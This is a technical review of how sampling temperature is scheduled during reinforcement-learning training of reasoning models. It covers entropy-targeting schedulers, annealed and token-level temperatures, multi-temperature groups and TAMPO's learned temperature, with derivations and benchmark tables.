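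Liao and colleagues present the formula as returning entropy to its initial level. With real models, a single adjustment would fall far short, but the rule works because the trainer reapplies it at every step. If entropy grows with the square of τ, each step near τ = 1 closes about 14% of the remaining gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, so half the gap is gone after about five steps of a 480-step run. While training keeps sharpening the policy, entropy settles a little below the target, by about 7% if each update alone would reduce entropy by 1%.

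So the error in the formula makes the controller slow, which may be an advantage. Average entropy varies from batch to batch because the problems differ, and a rule that made the full correction every time would change the temperature in response to this noise.

This controller would have been too slow for Skywork-OR1's runs with two or four updates per batch, which lost nearly all their entropy within a few steps. Liao and colleagues make only one update per batch, so their runs are less likely to lose entropy that quickly.

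The rule has no upper limit on temperature and no check on accuracy. If training left the three tokens with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, restoring the original entropy of 0.36 nats would take a temperature of about 2.6. The Polaris team found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy was already collapsing above 1.55. GLM-4.5's accuracy check would be a sensible addition.

The derivation also covers only one position at a time. *SCOPE-RL* (2025), another study of controlling entropy through temperature, distinguishes two ways an update changes the entropy of a whole response. The update alters the distribution at the current position, and it changes which contexts the model is likely to reach later. Changing the sampling temperature has both effects too. If hotter sampling leads the model into text where its next-token distribution has higher entropy, the entropy of the response will rise by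 more than a calculation at a fixed position can predict.

Finally, the results depend on the target. Setting it from the first batch means the user doesn't have to choose a number, but it also preserves whatever entropy the model had at a temperature of 1. If a model starts out too uniform, the rule would keep it that way. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report on unusually long training runs at NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested an entropy bonus that switches on and off around a target. The bonus slowed entropy collapse, but they found that the target was another sensitive setting that needed careful calibration.

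### Lowering the target late in training

Liao and colleagues want a model to explore early and to concentrate on its best choices towards the end. In the last part of training they therefore lower the target along half a cosine wave:

H_target(t) = H_init · [η + (1 − η) · ½(1 + cos(π·(t − t_a)/(t_max − t_a)))]

Here t_a is the step at which annealing (the gradual lowering) begins, t_max is the last step, and η is the final target as a fraction of the initial entropy. They start annealing at 60% of training and set η to 0.9. In a run of 480 steps, the target stays at its initial value until step 288, then falls to 98.5% of that value at step 336, 95% at step 384 and 90% at step 480. The cosine makes the target fall slowly at the beginning and end of annealing.

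This is a small reduction. They also tried final targets of 0.8 and 0.85 and found training unstable. The reason is unclear, because entropy fell rapidly in the plain GRPO runs, which still finished with good scores.

Lowering the target only slowed the rise in temperature, because the policy was still sharpening faster than the target was falling.

### The comparison with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus can also keep the policy from sharpening, and Liao and colleagues tested both methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained it on 10,000 competition problems for three epochs, with 64 prompts per batch, eight rollouts per prompt and responses of up to 6,000 tokens. They ran each configuration three times, evaluated every model at a temperature of 1, and averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

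| Training method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at a fixed temperature of 1 | 51.17 | 79.76 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 49.67 | 78.37 |
| GRPO with the temperature scheduler | 51.43 | 81.83 |
| GRPO with the scheduler and annealing | 51.86 | 80.68 |

The bonus kept entropy higher than plain GRPO but gave the worst scores in both columns. Liao and colleagues attribute this to prompts on which all rollouts get the same reward. Those rollouts have zero advantage, so the update for those prompts comes entirely from the bonus.

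At τ = 1, the gradient of entropy with respect to the logit of token j is −pⱼ·(ln pⱼ + H). In the three-token example, these gradients are −0.23, +0.18 and +0.04. The entropy bonus therefore lowers the first token's logit and raises the other two, even if the first token is the only correct choice and all eight rollouts succeeded by choosing it. Groups in which every rollout succeeds become more common as the model improves. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't have this side effect, because a group with zero advantages doesn't change the weights at any temperature.

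The explanation is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Liao and colleagues fixed the bonus coefficient at 0.0001 while the scheduler adjusted the temperature at every step. Jin and colleagues used a bonus with an adaptive coefficient and saw accuracy improve. A fairer test would adjust the bonus toward the same entropy target as the scheduler. Another would combine the bonus with DAPO's filter for mixed groups, so that the bonus never acts alone.

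The scheduler's gain is almost entirely in pass@16, where it added 2.1 points. Most of that comes from AIME 2024, where pass@16 rose from 59.8% to 65.6%, a difference of fewer than two of its 30 problems. Pass@16 also rose by 0.9 points on MATH500 and 1.4 points on OlympiadBench. The scheduler and plain GRPO have nearly the same pass@1, since a gain on AIME offset a loss on AMC.

Evaluating every model at a temperature of 1 probably lowered the pass@16 of the models trained with the scheduler. They were sampling above 1 at the end of training, so their test answers were less varied than their training rollouts, whereas the plain GRPO model sampled at 1 in both training and evaluation. But the plain model might also have gained pass@16 from a higher decoding temperature alone. A comparison at matched entropy, like the one in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity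 in LLMs*, would check for this. In that study, the trained model stayed fairly accurate across temperatures, while the base model got worse above 1.0.

Annealing made the model more consistent but lost some of the variety the scheduler had provided, raising pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowering pass@16 by 1.2 points. The effect depended on difficulty. On MATH500, the easier set, annealing raised pass@1 from 73.3% to 74.7%, but on AIME the model without annealing was better at every number of attempts tested. Liao and colleagues suggest setting different temperatures for easy and hard problems, which Oh and colleagues later tried in multi-turn tasks.

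### The larger headline result

The paper's best-known figures are for its complete method, which also changes how many rollouts each problem gets. On AIME 2024, this method improved a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 5.3 points and its pass@16 by 3.3 points over GRPO.

After each epoch, the trainer ranks the problems by their average reward and moves rollouts from easy ones to hard ones, keeping the total fixed. Each problem gets eight rollouts in the first epoch, six to ten in the second, and four to twelve in the third. More attempts at a hard problem make at least one correct answer more likely. By the third epoch, the share of problems with no correct rollout was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than without the reallocation.

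Liao and colleagues also trained models without this reallocation, so the effects of the two parts can be separated. The table gives pass@1 / pass@16, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | With scheduler and annealing | With rollout reallocation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.17 / 79.76 | 51.86 / 80.68 | 52.47 / 82.20 |
| 7B | 60.40 / 85.63 | 61.05 / 86.05 | 61.95 / 87.64 |

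For the 7B model, scheduling and annealing together added 0.65 points of pass@1 and 0.42 of pass@16. On AIME alone, they raised pass@1 from 37.5% to 39.8% and left pass@16 unchanged at 73.3%. All of the improvement in pass@16 on AIME, and more than half of the improvement in pass@1, appeared only when the rollouts were also reallocated. There is no published 7B run with the scheduler alone, although at 1.5B that version had the best pass@16 among those without reallocation. The evidence for the temperature rule therefore comes mainly from the 1.5B model.

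### Kimi K2's falling temperature

Moonshot AI took the opposite approach to temperature when training Kimi K2 in 2025. It sampled at a high temperature in the initial stages of reinforcement learning, then lowered the temperature on a decay schedule. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, far more than the models in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

The Kimi K2 team names creative writing and complex reasoning as tasks for which the high initial temperature was crucial. Early in training, varied responses help the model find effective strategies and make it less likely to settle on a poor one too soon. Later, they argue, the same temperature adds too much randomness and makes the output less reliable and consistent. They have not published the temperatures, the shape of the schedule, or a comparison with a constant temperature, so we know that a large laboratory considered a decay worth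 using but not how much it helped.

Its training also differs from the GRPO recipes in ways that could change the best schedule. The loss has no clipped ratio. For each response it squares the quantity

r − r̄ − c·log(π_new/π_old)

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the mean reward of the group, and c is a constant that limits how far the policy moves in one update. (The developers write c as τ, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature.) A further loss term trains the model on selected high-quality text to prevent forgetting. Both terms affect how fast the policy sharpens, so a temperature schedule that suited Kimi K2 might not suit GRPO.

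No fixed rule can score creative writing, so the model compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and the rankings determine the reward. An awkward or incoherent sentence can therefore directly lower a response's reward. In mathematics, when only the final answer is checked, such a sentence affects the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. The case for lowering the temperature once the model has found good strategies is thus stronger for writing than for mathematics.

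The training of DeepSeek-R1 followed a similar pattern. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled at a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, where they found that higher temperatures led to incoherent text. The second stage mixed reasoning problems with general requests, although instruction data and preference-based rewards came in only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. They also fine-tuned the model again between the two stages. They therefore lowered the temperature for a different checkpoint and a different mix of tasks, rather than decaying it within a single run.

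### How far the schedules conflict

The entropy of the rollouts depends on both the temperature and how much the policy has sharpened during training, so advice to raise the temperature and advice to lower it don't necessarily conflict. Suppose training multiplies every logit in the three-token example by 1.5. Before this change, sampling at τ = 1 gave an entropy of 0.36 nats. The table gives the entropy after the change for different temperatures late in training.

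| Late temperature | Entropy of the samples (nats) | What the trainer has done |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.36 | Held entropy at its initial value |
| 1.41 | 0.32 | Lowered the target to 0.9 of its initial value |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | Kept the temperature fixed |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | Lowered the temperature |

In the second row, the temperature is 41% higher than at the start and entropy is 10% lower. Annealing produced this same combination of higher temperature and lower entropy in Liao et al.'s experiments. Liao et al. and Kimi K2 give nearly the same reason for reducing randomness late in training, even though the temperature rose in the first case and fell in the second. A lower temperature can also leave entropy unchanged. If training flattened the policy by shrinking every logit by a fifth, lowering τ from 1 to 0.8 would keep entropy at its starting value.

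Still, part of the conflict is real. Polaris restores diversity to its original level at each new stage, and Liao and colleagues found training unstable below 90% of the initial entropy. Unless Kimi K2's policy became flatter during training, its temperature decay reduced entropy further than a fixed temperature would have, but no published curve shows how far entropy fell. Dang and colleagues let rewards set the temperature, and it also falls.

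The most direct evidence against lowering the temperature late in training comes from Liu, Diao and colleagues, who started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Liao and colleagues. In a comparison early in training, a temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards at first, but training then became unstable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped. A temperature of 1.2 started lower but overtook it. They repeated the comparison in the seventh of eight successive runs, when the model was already strong and a lower temperature might have been expected to help. The higher temperature again gave better rewards and steadier validation scores. They present these results as curves and caution that the best temperature may depend on the model.

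In the same study, a high temperature alone wasn't enough for long training. It raised entropy at the beginning, but entropy then kept falling, so the collapse was only delayed. The final recipe combined a temperature of 1.2 with a small KL penalty and an upper clipping bound of 1.4. The trainers also replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time, so that the penalty would not hold the policy too close to its starting point.

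How much training remains may explain some of the disagreement. A run that will continue for thousands of steps still needs varied rollouts to find solutions to problems the model can't yet solve. Near the end of training, little time is left to use new discoveries, and Petrenko and colleagues found that differences in entropy during only the last steps hardly affected accuracy. A late reduction may therefore do little harm and bring the training distribution closer to the one users will sample from. With the matched ratio, the finished model would also be suited to the lower temperatures that most applications use, unlike Polaris-4B.

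## Varying the temperature within a response or a group

Fixed temperatures, staged increases and entropy targets all apply one temperature to every token of a rollout. A few tokens determine which method the model tries, while most finish a word, copy a number or carry out routine algebra. A temperature high enough to vary the choice of method also adds mistakes to the routine steps.

Two studies from 2025 therefore vary τ within a response. Yang and colleagues lower it as the response goes on, a method they call Exploratory Annealed Decoding (EAD). Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, raise it where the model is uncertain. They also sample the rollouts for one prompt at several temperatures.

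### The case for exploring early

EAD is based on the idea that early tokens set the direction of a solution and later ones fill in the details. As evidence, Yang and colleagues measured entropy at each position while Llama-3-8B-Instruct reasoned through questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Average entropy fell as the responses went on.

They also give a theoretical argument that expected entropy can't rise from one position to the next, because the model has more context each time. The argument holds for a stationary process, whose statistics are the same at every position, but a written answer isn't stationary. More context reduces the uncertainty about a given token, but the next position holds a different token. For example, if a model always opens with "The answer is" and then guesses a digit, its entropy is highest at the digit.

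Averaging entropy by position can also hide late choices. Suppose that one late position in ten is a 60/40 choice, that the rest are certain, and that the choices fall in different places in different responses. Average entropy is then only 0.067 nats at every late position, yet 1,000 late tokens contain about 100 choices. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 turns each into a 98/2 choice. Yang and colleagues concede that individual rollouts can have uncertain positions late on, but cite earlier work in which the probability of such uncertainty falls exponentially with position.

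Their other evidence is a forking experiment with a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Responses branched at different points, and a vote among the branches decided the answer. The vote was more accurate on MMLU when responses branched early than when they branched late. Branches that split late share most of their reasoning, including its mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that every branch contains. But branches that split early also differ at later tokens, so the experiment compares variety through most of the response with variety only near the end, and doesn't test whether late tokens should be sampled at a low temperature.

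*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studies only the first meaningful token of a response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th most likely a probability of 0.000013. Forcing the model to start with the 20th most likely token gave an accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 87.7% for the most likely one. The continuations also became more varied in meaning, even when the first token was excluded from the measurement.

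This supports early exploration but not the entropy argument for it. The model gives its top opening word a high probability, but varying that word is still easy and useful because everything afterwards depends on it. Temperature is a poor way to vary it, because even at τ = 2 the 20th most likely opening word has a probability of only about 0.0018, which gives a group of eight rollouts a 1.4% chance of including it.

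### The annealing schedule

EAD sets the temperature of the token at position t to

τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min)

At t = 0 the exponential is 1, so the temperature starts at τ_max. It then falls, slowly at first and faster later, until it reaches τ_min. A larger d makes the cooling slower. The default settings are τ_max = 1.2, τ_min = 0.1 and an initial d of 25. With these settings, the temperature passes 1 at t = d·ln 1.2, after about 5 tokens, and reaches τ_min at t = d·ln 2.1, after about 19.

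Responses get longer during training, so with a constant d, more and more tokens would be sampled at very low temperatures, where models repeat themselves or drift off topic. Yang and colleagues therefore add 5 to d at every training step, up to a limit of 40,000. The table shows the effect, with the average temperature calculated for a 1,000-token response.

| Training step | d | Tokens until τ = 1 | Tokens until the floor | Average τ |
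|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 525 | 96 | 390 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 2,025 | 369 | 1,502 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5,025 | 916 | 3,728 | 1.09 |

The 21-fold increase in d over the first 100 steps is far more than is needed to keep pace with longer responses. EAD lowers the temperature within each response but raises temperatures overall as training proceeds, as Polaris does, over a much wider range. By step 1,000, a 1,000-token response is sampled at a high temperature almost to the end. A fair test of the cooling within each response would compare EAD with a uniform temperature that rises in the same way during training, but Yang and colleagues report no such run.

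EAD makes an exception for the opening tokens, holding τ at 1 for a set number of them (10 in the paper's illustration of the schedule). Models in this kind of training often start with a stock phrase or repeat the question, and the exception leaves that text undisturbed. If the formula counts positions from the start of the response, the temperature at token 10 is 0.71 when d = 25, so no token is sampled above 1 until d reaches 55 at step 6. The exception also keeps τ at 1 for the first token, where Kim and No found that variety does little harm.

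*Look Inward to Explore Outward* uses EAD as a baseline but changes the schedule. Temperature stays at 1.2 for the first 10 tokens, then decays geometrically. The decay rate starts at zero and grows during training, so temperature falls faster within a response later in the run. This is the reverse of Yang and colleagues' schedule, so the baseline's results are weak evidence about the original method.

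### How well annealing works

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a dataset of 860,000 math problems, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. They compared EAD with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, mostly in DAPO training. To give every run the same problems and rewards, they switched off DAPO's filter that keeps only mixed groups and its penalty on long responses.

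They report pass@16 and worst@16. Worst@16 measures reliability, since it counts a problem as solved only if all 16 answers are correct. For a problem with success rate p, worst@16 is p¹⁶, or 19% when p is 0.9 and 85% when p is 0.99.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) is a capped reweighting that corrects for the sampler. On pass@16, EAD beat the fixed temperatures with both small models when run without TIS, but only with Llama when TIS was added. On worst@16, EAD's advantage was stable only with TIS. The correction seems to improve reliability but reduce variety somewhat. The small models' advantage shrank as training continued, whereas the 7B model kept its pass@16 gain throughout.

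The results are presented as curves rather than final scores. Yang and colleagues estimate by resampling that the standard deviation of each score is well below one point, and conclude that all the differences are significant. Their estimate leaves out the variation between training runs.

They also show an EAD run on the 1.5B model that became unstable, which they attribute to the gap between the sampler and the policy at τ = 1. A floor of 0.1 widens that gap so much that, in the three-token example, the sampler would draw the second token about once in ten billion attempts, and TIS would almost never have a sample of it to reweight.

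Yang and colleagues raised the minimum temperature, τ_min, to 0.8 for the 7B model because it produced plausible but incorrect solutions at very low temperatures. With d = 25, the temperature reaches this minimum after about 8 tokens, so nearly all sampling early in the run takes place at 0.8. None of the baselines used a fixed temperature near 0.8, although Liu and colleagues got their best results at 0.85 with a model fine-tuned from the same base. Part of the gain on the 7B model may therefore come from a better overall temperature. The 7B model trained with EAD also wrote longer answers to hard problems, which may have added to the gain.

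EAD also beat fixed temperatures when combined with standard GRPO, which has a KL penalty and tighter clipping, and with the method from Cui and colleagues that clips high-covariance tokens. The benefit evidently doesn't depend on a particular loss.

With fixed temperatures, entropy fell from the start of training. With EAD, it recovered partway through, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the policy escaping a local optimum. A simpler explanation is that the sampler was getting hotter over the same period as d rose. They define entropy at τ = 1, so the sampling temperature doesn't directly change the measurement, but hotter samples can still lead the model into text where its next token is less certain.

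EAD worked well with 4 or 8 rollouts per prompt. With 16, it still beat the fixed temperatures, but by less. If better sampling raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one correct rollout rises by 16 percentage points with 8 rollouts, 11 with 16, and about 0.1 with the 64 used for T1.

The cleanest evidence for early exploration comes from a test without training. Yang and colleagues sampled answers from unmodified Qwen2.5 models with d = 25, which made sampling almost deterministic after 19 tokens. Majority votes over these answers were more accurate than votes over answers sampled at fixed temperatures, for most numbers of samples. Variety in a few early tokens was thus enough to make voting useful, though near-deterministic decoding may also have made individual answers more accurate.

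### Temperatures that follow entropy

Zhuang and colleagues set the temperature by the model's uncertainty instead of by position. Before sampling a token, they compare the entropy of its untempered distribution with the entropies of recently generated tokens. Tokens with entropy in the top k% get a high temperature, and the others get a low one. Kim and No give the official code's defaults as 1.2 for the top 40%, 1.0 for the rest, and a comparison window of the last 100,000 tokens. Because the threshold depends on recent entropies, about 40% of tokens still get the high temperature after entropy has fallen.

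Zhuang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens "reasoning tokens" and the others "knowledge tokens". Unlike EAD, their rule can respond to a decision at the end of a response, but it may mainly protect the routine tokens. At a position with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, raising τ from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance of an unlikely token from 0.10% to 0.34%. Over 1,000 such positions, the rule avoids an increase from 1 stray token to 3.4 on average. A 60/40 choice only becomes 58/42 at 1.2, so the higher temperature hardly changes choices that are already balanced. It has more effect at moderately uncertain positions, where it raises a probability from 0.090 to 0.125 in the three-token example.

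The comparison between the rule and DAPO at fixed temperatures used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and eight rollouts per prompt. All scores are percentages. The AIME averages come from 256 answers per problem at a decoding temperature of 0.2, and pass@256 uses a temperature of 0.6.

| Training | AIME 2024 average | AIME 2024 pass@256 | AIME 2025 average | AIME 2025 pass@256 | Minerva | Olympiad |
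|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| DAPO at 1.0 | 18.0 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 51.7 | 28.7 | 36.0 |
| DAPO at 1.2 | 17.5 | 57.4 | 10.6 | 53.3 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| Token-level temperatures | 23.5 | 55.4 | 11.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 38.2 |

The rule scored 2.1 points more than DAPO at temperature 1.2, averaged over the four benchmarks without the pass@256 columns. Most of this gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, pass@256 fell below the untrained model's. This looks more like a loss of variety than the effect Zhuang and colleagues propose, which is that stronger exploration spreads probability over more solution paths. A wider spread should make it more likely that at least one of 256 answers is correct.

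In an ablation, Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the loss should use the same temperatures as the sampler. One run used each token's sampling temperature when updating the policy, and the other used a single base temperature for every token. The matched run performed better and was more stable, especially early in training, when gradients were large. This is direct evidence for the matched importance ratio, at least for temperatures of this kind.

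The same remedy would suit EAD less well. At τ = 0.1, most sampled tokens have a probability close to 1, where the gradient of a matched log-probability vanishes. With a matched loss, the model would therefore learn very little from the low-temperature part of a response. Computing the loss at τ = 1 keeps those tokens in the update but creates the mismatch that TIS has to correct.

The rule was less successful with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Archer, a method that constrains low-entropy tokens more strongly than high-entropy ones. With Archer, a fixed temperature of 1.0 gave the best pass@1, and 1.2 gave the best pass@128. Token-level temperatures performed comparably for about 100 steps, but then test performance dropped sharply. Training reward stayed level with that of the run at 1.0, so monitoring it would not have revealed the drop. Zhuang and colleagues fixed the problem by assigning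 1.2 to half of the tokens and 1.0 to the other half. Pass@1 then matched the run at 1.0, and pass@128 exceeded it.

Zhuang and colleagues also raised the temperature during training. When they raised it for all tokens, jumps of 0.1 every 50 steps did about as well as a steady linear increase, but jumps of 0.05 every 25 steps reduced accuracy and shortened responses. They suggest that the smaller jumps came before the policy had adapted to the previous ones. But a linear increase also gives the policy no time to adapt between changes, and it worked well, so the difference may be noise between runs. With token-level temperatures, the larger jumps gave the best pass@1 and the linear increase the best pass@32.

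A test in *TGRL* raises doubts about whether entropy identifies the tokens where temperature matters. The test takes correct answers that Qwen3-32B sampled at a high temperature, replaces a short span in each with tokens that are likely at a low temperature, and has the model continue from there. Replacing high-entropy spans made 7.6% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.7% for random spans and 12.1% for spans where the token distributions at the two temperatures differed most. The ranking is uncertain because each targeted method was tested on only 224 answers, with 17 failures for high-entropy spans and 27 for spans where the distributions differed most.

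### Several temperatures for one prompt

Zhuang and colleagues also give each rollout of a prompt its own temperature. The best fixed temperature takes a lot of compute to find and may change during training, so they use a mixture to reduce the risk of a bad choice.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested on MATH500. Fixed temperatures gave satisfactory results only below 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 improved about as quickly as the fastest-improving fixed temperature and surpassed it at step 95. Adding token-level temperatures to the mixture raised accuracy to 57.1% and made training steadier late in the run.

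More extreme mixtures did surprisingly little harm. Combining 1.0 with temperatures of 1.8 to 2.1 matched the best fixed temperature, which reached about 56% accuracy. Replacing the higher temperatures with 2.8 to 3.1 still gave 51%. If the trainer assigns five temperatures in turn to eight rollouts, as Kim and No say the official code does, only two rollouts have a temperature of 1.0. Text sampled near 3 is probably almost all nonsense, so those two must have supplied nearly all the successes. Zhuang and colleagues' mixtures therefore seem to protect against a badly chosen temperature more than they help find new solutions.

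Kim and No ran an independent test, training and evaluating Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. All methods used GRPO with eight rollouts and differed only in how they sampled them. The last three rows are their own variations. In two of them, the trainer picks four of the model's 20 most likely tokens uniformly at random at one position and continues each one twice.

| Sampling method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
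|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 1 | 84.53 | 95.38 | 98.64 |
| Rollouts at 1.0 to 1.4 | 85.06 | 95.45 | 98.33 |
| Token-level temperatures | 85.67 | 95.68 | 97.95 |
| First token at τ = 2 | 85.59 | 95.83 | 98.56 |
| Equal choice at the first token | 86.28 | 96.13 | 99.39 |
| Equal choice at the most uncertain early token | 85.37 | 95.45 | 97.95 |

Both of Zhuang and colleagues' methods improved pass@1 and pass@8 slightly but lowered pass@64. Of the test's 1,319 problems, plain GRPO left about 18 unsolved after 64 attempts, the rollout mixture about 22 and the token-level rule about 27. These differences are small, although the token-level rule's drop is consistent with its lower pass@256 on AIME 2025.

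Only the equal choice at the first token improved all three scores. Its pass@1 averaged 86.2% over three repetitions, compared with 84.6% for plain GRPO. The same procedure did less well at the highest-entropy position among the first 64 tokens. This suggests that adding variety early works better than adding it where the model is uncertain, which favours EAD's principle over the entropy rule. It also suggests that EAD's exception for opening tokens leaves out the most useful position.

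### What the group average means

When all the rollouts in a GRPO group are sampled at the same temperature, their mean reward estimates how well the sampler does on that prompt. If the temperatures differ, the mean combines results from several samplers and may not match how well any one of them does.

Suppose three of four rollouts succeed at τ = 1, and one of four succeeds at τ = 1.4. The table compares the rollouts' advantages when each temperature forms its own group and when all eight rollouts form one group.

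| Rollout | Separate groups | One mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at τ = 1 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Failure at τ = 1 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Success at τ = 1.4 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Failure at τ = 1.4 | −0.58 | −1 |

Separate groups give a rare success at the higher temperature three times the weight of a common one at the lower temperature. The mixed group treats them alike. It also gives the cooler rollouts an average advantage of +0.5 and the hotter ones −0.5. *TGRL* derives the general formula for a rollout at the higher temperature:

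A = (R − R̄_hot)/σ + (n_cool/n) · (R̄_hot − R̄_cool)/σ

R is the rollout's reward, R̄_hot and R̄_cool are the mean rewards at the two temperatures, and σ is the standard deviation of rewards across the whole group. The group has n rollouts, of which n_cool are cool. The first term compares the rollout with others at its own temperature. The second shifts every hot rollout by the same amount. For the successful hot rollout in the example, the terms are 1.5 and −0.5.

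The effect of the shift depends on the importance ratio. If the trainer applies each rollout's own temperature in the loss, the shift roughly cancels on average and mostly adds noise, because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the distribution that produced the samples. The update then improves the expected reward across the mixture of temperatures.

If the trainer computes the loss at τ = 1 for every rollout, the shift doesn't cancel. The hot rollouts' average advantage of −0.5 pushes the policy away from the hot sampler's distribution. At the three-token position, this adds +0.045, −0.033 and −0.011 to the gradients on the three logits, so the policy sharpens even if the choice there doesn't affect the reward. If the hot rollouts had done better, the policy would have flattened. A single-temperature group doesn't have this effect at the start of a response.

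*TGRL* deliberately uses the mixed average. It samples one rollout at 0.3 and three at 1.2, and trains only on the three hot ones, with a matched ratio. The cool rollout is a reference, and the reward gap between the two temperatures is meant to measure what exploration gains on each prompt. With only one reference rollout, this measurement is very noisy. If every rollout succeeds half the time, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.58. The matched ratio also makes the shift cancel on average, so the gap can do little to train the policy to explore.

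The reference can still create an update when there would otherwise be none. If all three hot rollouts succeed and the cool one fails, each hot rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 instead of zero. This matters in groups as small as four, where all the rewards are often the same. Compared with GRPO at a temperature of 1.2, the mixed group raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 67.0% to 68.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 66.2% to 67.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Giving more weight to tokens whose distributions differ most between the two temperatures raised the averages to 69.4% and 70.2%.

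*MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains models to follow instructions with several constraints, and samples each group at a range of temperatures to make uniform rewards less common. Besides the usual group-relative advantage, it scores each response against a fixed baseline, an imaginary response that meets each constraint with probability one half. With four constraints, the baseline has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a response that meets three of them is one standard deviation above the mean, regardless of the temperatures of the other rollouts. As the model improves, however, most responses beat the baseline and this score becomes positive on average. If the loss is computed at τ = 1, the score would then pull the policy towards the sampling distributions at all the temperatures used.

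## Learning the temperature from rewards

The temperature rules described so far are all fixed before training. Some use rewards to decide when to change the temperature, as GLM-4.5's does when it waits for a plateau, but the rules themselves don't improve. Two methods from 2026 learn the temperature while the model trains. Temperature Adaptive Meta Policy Optimization (TAMPO), which Dang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, learns one temperature for a whole batch, while *Look Inward to Explore Outward* learns one for every token.

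### How TAMPO chooses a temperature

The trainer keeps a probability distribution over ten candidate temperatures, from 0.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Dang and colleagues call this distribution a meta-policy. A training step goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws one temperature from the distribution and samples every rollout in the batch at it (eight rollouts for each of 32 questions).
2. It scores the rollouts, computes their advantages and updates the model with ordinary GRPO, using the matched ratio.
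3. It computes how likely each rollout would have been at all ten candidates. This takes no new text, because only the number that divides the logits changes.
4. For each rollout, it turns the ten log-likelihoods into weights that sum to 1, using sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give a weight of exactly zero. It multiplies the weights by the rollout's advantage.
5. It averages the results over the batch, which gives each candidate a score, and adds them to a moving average in which the newest batch counts for 5%.
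6. It subtracts the lowest average from all ten and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the new distribution.

A correct rollout therefore raises the scores of the temperatures that make it likely, and a wrong one lowers them. The next temperature is drawn using top-p sampling at 0.7, which limits the draw to the most probable candidates. For the first 10% of training, the sampling temperature stays fixed at 1.0 while rewards already update the distribution over temperatures.

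### Why the likelihood has a single peak

Write β for 1/τ, qₜ for the policy's distribution at position t when τ = 1, and S for the sum of the log-probabilities that these distributions give to the rollout's tokens. The log-likelihood of the whole rollout at temperature τ is then

log P = β·S − Σₜ log Σₐ qₜ(a)^β

The first term is linear in β. The second derivative of each logarithm in the second term is a variance, which is never negative, so the whole curve is concave and has at most one peak. This still holds when thousands of positions are added up, because a sum of concave curves is concave. Replacing β by τ reverses and stretches the horizontal axis without creating new peaks.

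Dang and colleagues note two exceptions. If every token in a rollout is the model's top choice, the rollout's likelihood keeps rising as τ approaches zero. If many of its tokens are less probable than they would be under uniform sampling from the vocabulary, its likelihood can keep rising as τ increases.

At the peak, the rollout's average log-probability equals the average expected from the model at that temperature. The best-fitting temperature therefore measures how surprising the rollout's tokens were.

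### What the score measures

The temperature at which a good rollout is most likely can differ from the one that produces good rollouts most often. If the model's most likely answer to a question is correct, the success rate is highest near τ = 0. But a long correct answer sampled at τ = 1 will normally be most likely at a temperature close to 1, because it was drawn from that distribution.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured success rates directly, typically from 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and questions on mathematics, coding and social reasoning. The success rate nearly always had a single peak too. The peak was at zero for questions that the model solves deterministically and at a positive temperature for the others. Unlike the likelihood peak, which is specific to one sampled answer, this peak is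 a property of the question.

TAMPO's score can still indicate whether a temperature slightly above or below the one in use would earn more reward, but it is little help in deciding how far to move. A standard policy gradient estimates how expected reward changes with β by averaging each rollout's advantage times the slope of its log-likelihood. At the sampling temperature, the slope of TAMPO's score is nearly the same as this estimate, apart from the normalisation.

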